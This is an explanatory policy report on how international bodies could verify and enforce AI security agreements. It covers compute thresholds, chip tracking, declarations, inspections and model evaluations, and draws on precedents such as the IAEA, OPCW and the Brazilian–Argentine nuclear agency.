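# Institutions for Verifying and Enforcing AI Security Agreements

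## What AI security agreements would ask institutions to do

An AI security agreement is a commitment by two or more states to limit the development or military use of artificial intelligence where an accident or attack could do harm across borders. As in an arms-control treaty, each party gives up something valuable and wants to know whether the others have done the same. The parties can check compliance themselves or leave it to national agencies or an international organisation, such as the UN-backed institution that more than 20 leaders suggested in September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

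### Models, compute and data centres

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers train one by using software to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Further rounds of training teach it to solve problems, write code and follow instructions. The whole process is called a training run. It uses thousands of linked, specialised chips in data centres, which are large buildings equipped to power and cool them. "Compute" means either this hardware or the number of arithmetic operations it performs.

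Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, completes roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, equivalent to 5,000 chips running for 58 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes ten times as many chip-days. Newer chips reduce these figures, but a large run still occupies a building and draws megawatts of power for weeks.

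The weights of a finished AI model can fit on a disk or two, and a thief can copy them without removing the original. This is the main reason proposals for verification begin with chips. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the UN, argues that frontier AI requires compute, which outsiders can detect in large amounts, engineers can measure, and suppliers can withhold. One manufacturer, TSMC, also makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so even a simple count depends on which chips negotiators decide to include.

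### Four families of measure

Proposed agreements differ a good deal in what they would require someone to check.

Under a limit on training, the checker measures an activity. The limit is usually a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a rule applies, and the checker must establish that no run in the country exceeded it without permission. The threshold is not a very good proxy for danger. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

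Companies and researchers have therefore looked for other quantities to limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before its later rounds of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but noted that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of those later rounds. These effects can be large. Radar Digital lists three Claude models with nearly identical loss that scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable and having an independent auditor check the company's figures. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%.

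Mandatory testing concerns the model rather than the hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that developers must test how far a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it on a large scale. The checker has to know that the tested model is the one customers will get, and the test has to measure what it is meant to measure. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered the science of such evaluations so immature that many important properties might remain unverifiable even after engineers had solved the security problems.

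Controls on chips require someone to track who bought them, where they are, and whether they have moved. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips rather than search for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to find, the chip supply chain is narrow, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Chip controls also support limits on training, which achieve little if a state owns chips that nobody else knows about.

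Limits on military use are by far the hardest to check. Inspectors would need to know what a weapon or command system does in service, which armed forces have good reasons to keep secret. Software adds a difficulty that missiles did not, because an operator can load a different program after the inspector leaves. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a "very limited" degree today and to a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort. They rate rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after the same five years of effort.

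### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information on what a party does, continuously or at intervals. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping a specific commitment. Enforcement means imposing consequences after someone finds a breach. Under a ban on nuclear tests, for instance, recording a tremor with a seismometer is monitoring. Concluding that the tremor came from a bomb and not an earthquake is verification, and imposing sanctions on the state that set off the bomb is enforcement.

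*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting compliant states demonstrate their compliance. It also stresses that verification cannot replace enforcement.

Three treaty organisations come up often in this field. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Its safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

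The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. Its inspectors watched member states destroy their declared stockpiles, and they visit chemical plants whose products could also be used to make weapons.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that detect the tremors, sounds and radioactive traces of nuclear explosions. Its treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, so the organisation operates as a preparatory commission and cannot yet demand to inspect a suspected test site.

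AI proposals draw on the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty against superintelligence, applies the IAEA's bargain to chips by letting a country keep using them as long as supervision can verify that the use is safe. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes using the OPCW as the institutional model, especially for its dealings with industry, and adding a monitoring network that draws on the CTBTO's experience. The Biological Weapons Convention is the warning because it has no verification system. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under the convention until defectors revealed it.

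### One rule and seven functions

An AI security agreement might have a single rule, that any training run above 10²⁵ operations needs a licence. To make that rule work, institutions would have to perform seven functions: set the rule, collect declarations, monitor, inspect, evaluate models, judge compliance and respond to breaches.

Besides choosing a number, the drafters of the rule must define what counts as one run, including whether later training on top of an existing model adds to its total. They must also name who grants licences and on what grounds. Vague wording can lead to disputes. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) traces many of the early compliance disputes between Washington and Moscow to vague treaty language.

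Someone also needs the power to revise the compute threshold. Anthropic once treated 10²⁶ FLOPs as the starting point for regulation but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to a Chinese-language report from 凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If nobody can revise the threshold, every developer may comply with it while still building dangerous models below it. Baker and colleagues make the broader point that proving compliance with a technical rule does not prove that the rule achieves its purpose.

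Agreements would also require declarations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider checks the notification before granting access. States would presumably have to declare their data centres and chips as well. Without a declaration to check against, an inspector who finds 8,000 chips in use cannot tell whether anything is wrong. A duty to declare also makes cheating easier to prove, because an undeclared site is a breach whatever its chips were doing.

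Institutions also have to monitor between declarations, because a declaration describes only one moment. They can use shipping records, electricity consumption, satellite images or instruments inside the data centre. On the figures above, 5,000 chips would finish an unlicensed run in 58 days, so a body that relied on an annual visit could miss the run entirely.

Inspectors would visit sites to resolve questions that remote data leave open. A jump in electricity use, for example, might come from an illegal training run or from a popular new product, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify what chips are doing from power readings alone when a well-resourced state wants to deceive. Without a right to inspect, the suspicion would remain, and an innocent state would have no good way to show that it had complied. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Verification and implementation*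 distinguishes three types of inspection: baseline inspections, which establish an initial inventory; routine inspections, which follow a schedule; and challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of non-compliance.

The licence depends on evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Because a licensing office cannot test a model that does not exist yet, it would probably have to test the developer's previous model, then the new one at points during training and again before release. Without evaluators, officials would know, for example, that a training run used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but not whether the resulting model could help someone build a biological weapon.

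Somebody must then judge whether the evidence shows a violation. Suppose that a site with 20,000 chips cannot account for 400,000 of its chip-days over three months. An unlicensed run needs only 290,000, so the gap is large enough to hide one, but breakdowns and idle time might also explain it. Podvig and Woolf observe that compliance assessments are almost always a matter of judgement, even after careful analysis of the data. The American and Russian nuclear treaties had no separate body to adjudicate. Each side drew its own conclusions and raised its concerns in a joint commission, which worked when both governments wanted a solution. In an agreement with dozens of members and no accepted procedure for reaching a finding, each government would probably interpret the missing chip-days according to what it already believed about its rival.

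The last function is to respond to breaches. A clerical error may require only a corrected declaration, while a deliberate breach might lead to an order to stop the training run, the loss of the licence, a cut-off from new chips or sanctions against the state. UNIDIR notes that verification deters more strongly when a breach is likely to bring sanctions, and that it can do little about a party that does not mind getting caught. A developer that expects no penalty can train its model openly, and the other six functions will then only document the violation.

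Several organisations can share these functions. For example, a national office could license and test, an international inspectorate could visit data centres, and the member states could keep the decision on penalties. Someone must be responsible for each function and pass the results to whoever handles the next.

### Legal authority, expertise and access

All seven functions draw on legal authority, expertise and access. Legal authority is the right to take actions such as demanding a declaration, entering a building or withholding a licence. Expertise is the ability to understand the evidence. For AI, this requires people who can read a computing cluster's activity records or design a test for dangerous biological knowledge. Access is the practical opportunity to see the site, data, staff or model.

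Inspectors need a mandate, technical expertise and access to records, and lacking any one of these can make the other two useless. An inspector with a valid mandate who doesn't understand how developers train models may miss the evidence, and a specialist without a mandate will not be allowed into the site. An inspector who has both but can see only the data hall can count the chips but will learn little about how they are used.

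Access can make up for some missing technology. Many of the tools researchers want, such as chips that reliably report their own location, are not ready to withstand a determined state. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors who enter data centres, count the chips and set up cameras could do part of the same job immediately. Such inspections are intrusive, and Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness that proves compliance may also expose military or commercial secrets. According to UNIDIR, arms control usually follows a rule of reciprocity, so a state that wants to look deep into other countries' affairs must expect them to look as deep into its own.

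Experts' knowledge goes out of date as developers change their methods, so an inspectorate has to keep paying for research and training after the agreement is signed. Formal authority may also not be enough to get information from the people who know most. Baker and colleagues count staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among the few verification methods that need little preparation, but an engineer who talks to foreign inspectors needs protection from reprisal, and the government that would have to provide it may itself be suspected of violating the agreement.

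## Choosing the type of international body and who inspects

States that agree on a rule for AI must still decide what kind of organisation will carry it out and whose inspectors will visit the sites. These decisions are partly separate. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on inspectors but created no international organisation to employ them. The UN's climate panel, a common model in AI proposals, is an international organisation but does not carry out inspections.

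### Four models for an international body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups the jobs that an international body might do into four models, which it describes as idealised. An existing organisation could take on any of these roles, and one organisation could combine several.

| Model | Who would join | What it could do | Why states would take part | Main difficulty |
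|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Governments, with scientists from many countries | Assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks | They gain expert advice and accept no new rules | Thin research and political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Governments, perhaps with companies and civil society | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | Technical help, access to AI or chips, and the threat of import restrictions | Standards take longer to write than AI takes to change |
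| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies in partnership | Buy or build advanced AI and share it | Access to technology they could not afford alone | It may spread dangerous capabilities |
| AI Safety Project | Governments, AI companies and researchers | Do safety research with large amounts of compute | Shared research results | Companies may refuse access to their models |

Only the Governance Organization would check whether anyone kept a commitment, and Ho and colleagues leave open how intrusive its monitoring would be. In the mildest version, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more demanding body would audit each state's regulations and sometimes check whether the state enforces them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, already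 work this way. The most intrusive body would look for large data centres and inspect them. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and think adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult".

The other models are less directly relevant to a security agreement. A commission could help by building scientific consensus on the risks, since states are unlikely to open their data centres over a danger they don't believe in. But the climate panel's assessment at the time drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse by comparison. Ho and colleagues also doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build consensus effectively.

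The Collaborative could reward states that accept safety rules by giving only them access to its models. But a model capable enough to attract a reluctant state may also be dangerous if misused.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how an international body could audit governments. The proposed International AI Organization would certify states, while national regulators would oversee companies. To be certified, a state would have to write the international standards into its own law and show that its regulator can enforce them.

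The scheme follows the model of civil aviation. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have related policies. ICAO also helps states that fall short. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

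For AI, Trager and colleagues suggest requiring certified states to license large training runs, the companies behind them and the data centres that host them. Their example thresholds are 10²⁴ operations for a run and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. At the H100 speed used earlier, 1,000 chips need about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the two thresholds are fairly consistent. But a cluster of 300 chips would fall below the data-centre threshold and could finish the same run in just over three months.

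Any state could join. A small or poor state that cannot afford its own AI regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, but the state would still impose any penalties. Trager and colleagues would also let a few like-minded states start early and admit others over time. They don't insist on a treaty either. ICANN, the private non-profit that manages the internet's domain names, was created without one.

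The scheme would rely on trade restrictions to secure compliance. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In the stronger version, a state must put these restrictions into its own law to obtain a certificate. If a government then ignored an unlicensed training run and lost its certificate, its trading partners' existing laws would restrict trade with it without anyone having to assemble a sanctions coalition, and stopping the penalty would take political effort.

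Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties tied to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims. They also admit that customs officers cannot stop software as easily as goods, and that the departure of one very large market might lead others to leave in turn. The United States and China are both very large markets, so the threat of trade restrictions is weakest against the two states that matter most.

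The main reason to certify states is to protect secrets. Trager and colleagues think an international body that examined the most advanced companies directly would probably spread their methods to competitors, so national regulators would inspect the companies instead. This is a weakness in a security agreement, because the organisation would depend on each regulator for information about the companies, and a regulator is unlikely to report an illegal training run if its own government is behind it. The scheme also excludes AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

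### Building up from national rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that governments could add in stages over years or decades. The NPT is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons.

National regulation comes first. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, and their duties would grow as models became more capable. Regulators might later require a risk assessment, approve each run in advance, audit data centres and decide whether a company may release the finished model. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate the chips it needs.

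An International AI Agency would then bring the national systems into line with one another. Like the IAEA, it would both spread the benefits of the technology and check that members develop it safely. Belfield describes five phases:

1. National AI institutes evaluate a new generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and develop common tests through their international network.
3. Governments use AI summits to turn this shared practice into common safeguards.
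4. The agency begins to monitor compliance. It compares what companies publish with what they promised and with independent findings, and it tries out remote monitoring by cryptographic methods.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of frontier data centres.

In the trial audits, inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might open a random selection of racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the chips' monitoring features. Belfield treats full inspection as a distant goal and points out that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

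Belfield's third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to comply. Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state that failed to meet the agency's safeguards. He thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Stockpiling chips would not protect a state for long either, since new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

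The last institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would build frontier models together. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, where allied governments share the costs and receive different levels of access. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one on seven properties. The partnership comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he does not resolve the question, which he calls a major debate.

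A joint project would still need inspectors. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) discusses a related plan in which one secure international laboratory would do all research on superintelligence. The plan works only if nobody does such research elsewhere, so inspectors would have to look for unauthorised projects.

Trager and colleagues would have the international body monitor governments, while Belfield's agency would monitor companies and computing clusters, though he considers this a difference of degree. His agency could have more direct access to the evidence. But he thinks it would more likely consist of US allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Without China, the agency could stop allies from undercutting one another's safety rules but could give them little information about China's data centres.

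### Who inspects

The parties to an agreement can inspect one another, create a new organisation with its own inspectors, or assign inspections to an existing one.

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. They watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20. The factory still made a permitted missile with a very similar first stage, so a satellite photograph of a long canister could not have shown which missile was inside. Soviet inspectors monitored a Hercules plant in Utah in the same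 way.

Each team worked for its own government and did not have to convince a neutral official of anything. The arrangement also depended on a rough balance, because each side had a factory the other wanted to watch.

The Chemical Weapons Convention created its own inspectorate, the OPCW, which has about 100 inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead used the IAEA, which was already a decade old. Today the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

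#### What the Uppsala data show

In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students spent two days studying Uppsala University's arms-control data for lessons about AI. *Who Watches?*, by one of the teams (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), examines 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is a single arrangement for checking compliance, and one treaty can contain several. The team recorded who did the inspecting and whether the agreement had two parties or more than two.

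Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 were party-on-party. The 38 mechanisms in multilateral agreements varied more. About 20 (53%) were party-on-party, about 10 (26%) used a body created by the treaty, and about 8 (21%) used an outside body.

Chennery and colleagues found that institutional inspectors (those from a treaty body or an outside body) handled 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although these inspectors accounted for only 21% of all mechanisms. They conclude that an institution's credibility matters when relations are adversarial.

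This reading is plausible, since an accused state may find it easier to admit an international official than its accuser's officers. But with only 13 cases, the true share could be anywhere between about 42% and 87%, even if they were a random sample. They are not, because mechanisms from the same treaty have the same negotiators and circumstances. The bilateral result has a similar problem. Washington and Moscow wrote many of the best-known bilateral inspection treaties, so a habit of these two governments can appear in the data many times. The sample size is also slightly uncertain, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues give 33 treaties for the same 99 mechanisms.

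A larger difficulty is that the data include only agreements that states concluded, and so leave out proposals that governments rejected. For AI, those missing cases may be the most instructive. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The protocol failed. AI companies also worry about protecting their trade secrets.

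The counts also don't measure how well different inspectors caught violations. States choose inspectors to suit the weapon, the number of parties and the level of trust, so comparing totals cannot separate the inspector's effect from the effects of those factors.

The researchers' recommendations need support beyond the data. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments while preparing an international inspectorate. But "bilateral" in the data means between two states, which is quite different from a government inspecting a company. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty requires a purpose-built inspectorate, even though more than half of the multilateral mechanisms in the data operated without institutional inspectors.

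The practical argument for a single inspectorate is stronger than the statistical one. Mutual inspections become hard to coordinate as membership grows. If each of 30 members could inspect all the others, the treaty would have to provide for 870 pairings of inspector and host. A single inspectorate avoids this, and a suspected state would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. The argument is somewhat weaker if few members own large data centres. If only five of the 30 hosted inspections, there would be 145 pairings.

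Access also differs by type of inspector. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional inspectors tended to receive access to wider areas, while party-on-party inspectors examined particular items in more depth. An AI agreement would need both kinds of access, since inspectors would have to search for undeclared clusters and examine individual chips and records. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who cite the IAEA's permanent cameras and seals, report that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of party-on-party inspectors.

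States also monitor one another with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, methods that arms-control treaties call national technical means. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with these methods appear in bilateral agreements, as do all seven bans on concealment. Negotiators of a multilateral AI treaty would therefore have few precedents for a non-interference clause, although they might want one to protect a state that remotely monitors another's power use or chip shipments.

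#### The Argentine–Brazilian agency

Two rivals can also set up their own organisation. In the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil could both enrich uranium at plants that no international inspector visited, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 they created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Argentine inspectors check Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones, but on these missions they work for the agency, not their governments. Under a further agreement, in force since 1994, the IAEA also inspects both countries and reaches its own conclusions.

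ABACC thus keeps a useful feature of having the parties inspect each other, because the inspectors who look hardest come from the country with the most to fear from a violation. It adds common procedures and a permanent staff, and the IAEA's involvement gives other countries a reason to believe the results. Two leading AI states, such as the US and China, could copy this arrangement and share a small technical agency before they were ready to admit anyone else.

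Argentina and Brazil had done much to build trust before ABACC existed, however. Both had returned to civilian rule, and their presidents had toured each other's enrichment plants. Neither had a nuclear weapon to give up. ABACC shows that joint inspection can make an improving relationship between neighbours more secure, but it is weaker evidence that inspection can start between states whose relations are getting worse.

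### Wide membership and strong access

A body with many members has more legitimacy and leaves developers fewer places to escape the rules, but it has more governments to satisfy. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of frontier or like-minded states may have to deal with urgent risks at first, but warn that such groups can find it harder to enlist other countries later. Trager and colleagues add that allies share sensitive information more readily and, when they cannot share it, are more willing to trust one another's judgement.

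The IAEA combines nearly universal membership with intrusive inspections. By Belfield's count, 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it. But this combination took a long time to achieve and depends on unequal obligations. The agency's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Trager and colleagues point out that, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspections verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accepted no equivalent duty. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory, and later built its own weapons.

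An AI agency that copied this bargain would inspect every state except those with the most advanced models. That might keep dangerous AI from spreading, but it would not reassure the leading states about each other. The inspected states would also have reason to ask what they gain.

Diplomacy in 2026 has drawn broad support for an international AI body, but not from the leading powers. Quadratín's *Plantean ante la ONU crear organismo internacional para supervisar la IA* (2026) reports that the UN-backed institution leaders suggested in September might set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems pass certain levels of capability. Neither the United States nor China signed the proposal at first. The US government was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The signatories could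 build such a body without the two powers and have it test models sold in their own markets, but it would have no right to enter an American or Chinese data centre.

Voting rules can make membership more attractive to powerful states. Trager and colleagues list weighted votes, permanent board seats and decisions by consensus, which in practice tends to favour the powerful. The IAEA reserves ten board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. A similar rule for AI would give the leading states more control over an organisation that might inspect them, and the seats could change hands as the technology spread. The other members would still need enough votes to stop the leaders from writing rules that suit only themselves.

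The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed all dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. One explanation for its failure, reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI agreement that froze development while one country was ahead could meet the same response.

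A security agreement has to include the states whose AI programmes worry the others. A treaty with real inspections between two or three of these states would address more of the security problem than a treaty among 150 states that only report on themselves. The smaller treaty would still need wider support eventually, because developers could move to countries outside it.

### The dispute over copying the nuclear agency

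Public figures including the UN Secretary-General and the head of OpenAI have suggested an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, is unconvinced. In an interview reported in RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said nobody could put what is happening in Russia, China and the United States "into one bag" and pretend to govern it. He preferred to set some common criteria and work directly with leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom.

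Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that critics object to the comparison because AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology. They also object that AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, experts disagree about its dangers, and it changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps researchers describe strategic problems, learn from policies that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This is a good reason to study the IAEA, but anyone who wants to copy the agency still has to answer each objection.

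#### Software spreads

Unlike reactors, model weights can be copied and moved anywhere. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, says verification is almost impossible in technical terms. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he cites the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users and the ease of building AI into other systems. But he was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs would require monitoring far fewer sites.

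Belfield replies that only the finished model is intangible, and that inspectors can monitor training much as they monitor the centrifuges that enrich uranium. He estimates that a training run of 10²⁹ operations, possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, enough for a city of a million people.

The reply depends on how closely compute tracks danger, and Belfield says that algorithmic advances would make his proposals much less compelling. He took 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models needed fewer operations than that, which suggests that a regime with this threshold would already miss important systems. A lower threshold would cover them, but it would also cover more data centres and so weaken the comparison with a few large enrichment plants.

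Belfield's argument also addresses how developers make a model, but not where copies go afterwards. Trager and colleagues observe that many more people can run an advanced model than can train one. An inspectorate might therefore verify every large training run and still have no way to find a stolen copy. Security rules for model weights would have to cover that risk.

#### Companies own the assets

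States developed the first nuclear technology, but companies own most frontier models and the data centres where they are trained. These companies have trade secrets to protect and may resist inspectors even if their own government has agreed to admit them. The fear of spying has some basis, as Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets.

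The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects privately owned chemical plants, which is a partial precedent for inspecting private AI facilities. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to classify than a chemical agent such as sarin, which has no civilian use, because the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

The IAEA's treatment of intelligence is another precedent. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider information from national intelligence services. It had staff sign confidentiality agreements, let only a few people see the material, and kept its own ability to check what it received. Trager and colleagues think an AI body could handle company secrets similarly. It could also consider a safety standard that a state recommends without explaining the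 technical reason, although other members might then find the standard less persuasive. They expect some states would still withhold their most sensitive knowledge.

#### Progress is fast

The inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention date from 1997 and largely still work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this with AI, whose capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Ho and colleagues cite estimates from before 2023 that the cost of the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of operations needed fell at the same rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in four years. A treaty with a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would stop covering training runs for that capability after two years.

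Defenders of the nuclear model point out that the IAEA also started small and expanded its safeguards as it gained experience. That supports creating an agency that can expand, but the IAEA took more than a decade to reach its model inspection agreement. An AI body would need technical staff or expert panels with the power to revise thresholds and tests between meetings of governments. States would have to decide beforehand how far these revisions could go without their consent, since lowering a threshold could suddenly bring hundreds of data centres under inspection.

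#### Agreement and enforcement

Another difficulty, according to Wasil, is that experts still dispute when and how AI might cause a catastrophe, whereas the atomic bombings of 1945 had made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious before governments founded the IAEA. Belfield answers that more testing will produce better evidence, and that the leading states already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. But governments can agree that a threat exists and still disagree about whether an international body should deal with it, as the American position in September 2026 shows.

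The IAEA also has no power to punish. After whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear activities, IAEA inspectors established that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency reported the case to the UN Security Council. The sanctions and negotiations that followed depended on governments, and the resulting deal weakened when the United States withdrew in 2018. Wasil still sees value in the agency's work, because its inspections and technical briefings gave governments evidence to use in the negotiations.

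## Writing the legal mandate for access and inspection

An inspector has a right to enter another state only if that state has accepted a text granting it, and the state can lawfully refuse anything the text leaves out.

The IAEA works under three layers of legal text. Its founding Statute of 1957 gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only for projects that the agency assists or where a state asks for safeguards. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons therefore sign a safeguards agreement as well. These agreements follow a model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, which gives much narrower access than the Statute. The Additional Protocol of 1997 widened access again for the states that accept it. According to the IAEA's short official guide, *Additional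 Protocol*, it supplements a safeguards agreement and cannot stand alone.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler structure. It consists of a main text and three annexes, one of them on verification, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. A state that joins accepts the inspections along with the ban. Drafters of an AI treaty would probably want the same arrangement, since a state with something to hide could otherwise sign the ban and delay the inspection agreement.

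### Scope, definitions and declarations

The scope clause determines what inspectors may ask about. INFCIRC/153 covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that none goes into weapons. But a state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows, such as fuel for a submarine reactor, and the IAEA may not ask for classified details. If an AI treaty had a similar exception, a government could move chips into a military programme that inspectors could not see.

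Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. India's law implementing the convention permits industrial, agricultural, medical, protective and certain military purposes, according to the text published by NACWC, the country's national authority for the convention. Because the definition depends on purpose, it also covers newly invented poisons. But one general-purpose AI model can serve hundreds of purposes, so an AI treaty would also need numerical thresholds, which go out of date.

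The duty to declare gives inspectors something to check. Under INFCIRC/153, a state must submit its first inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and it must report later changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. These deadlines would be too slow for AI. A state that received 5,000 H100 chips on 1 March would have until 30 April, 60 days later, to report them, but the chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in 58 days.

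*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes an AI version of the nuclear inventory that would list a data centre's chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve soon because no institution has the power to make companies submit an inventory.

### Routine access and undeclared sites

INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections to "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed on, and to the related records. Inspectors give 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere, although the agency may make some visits unannounced. The document limits inspection of a reactor to a sixth of a person-year annually, or about 50 inspector-days.

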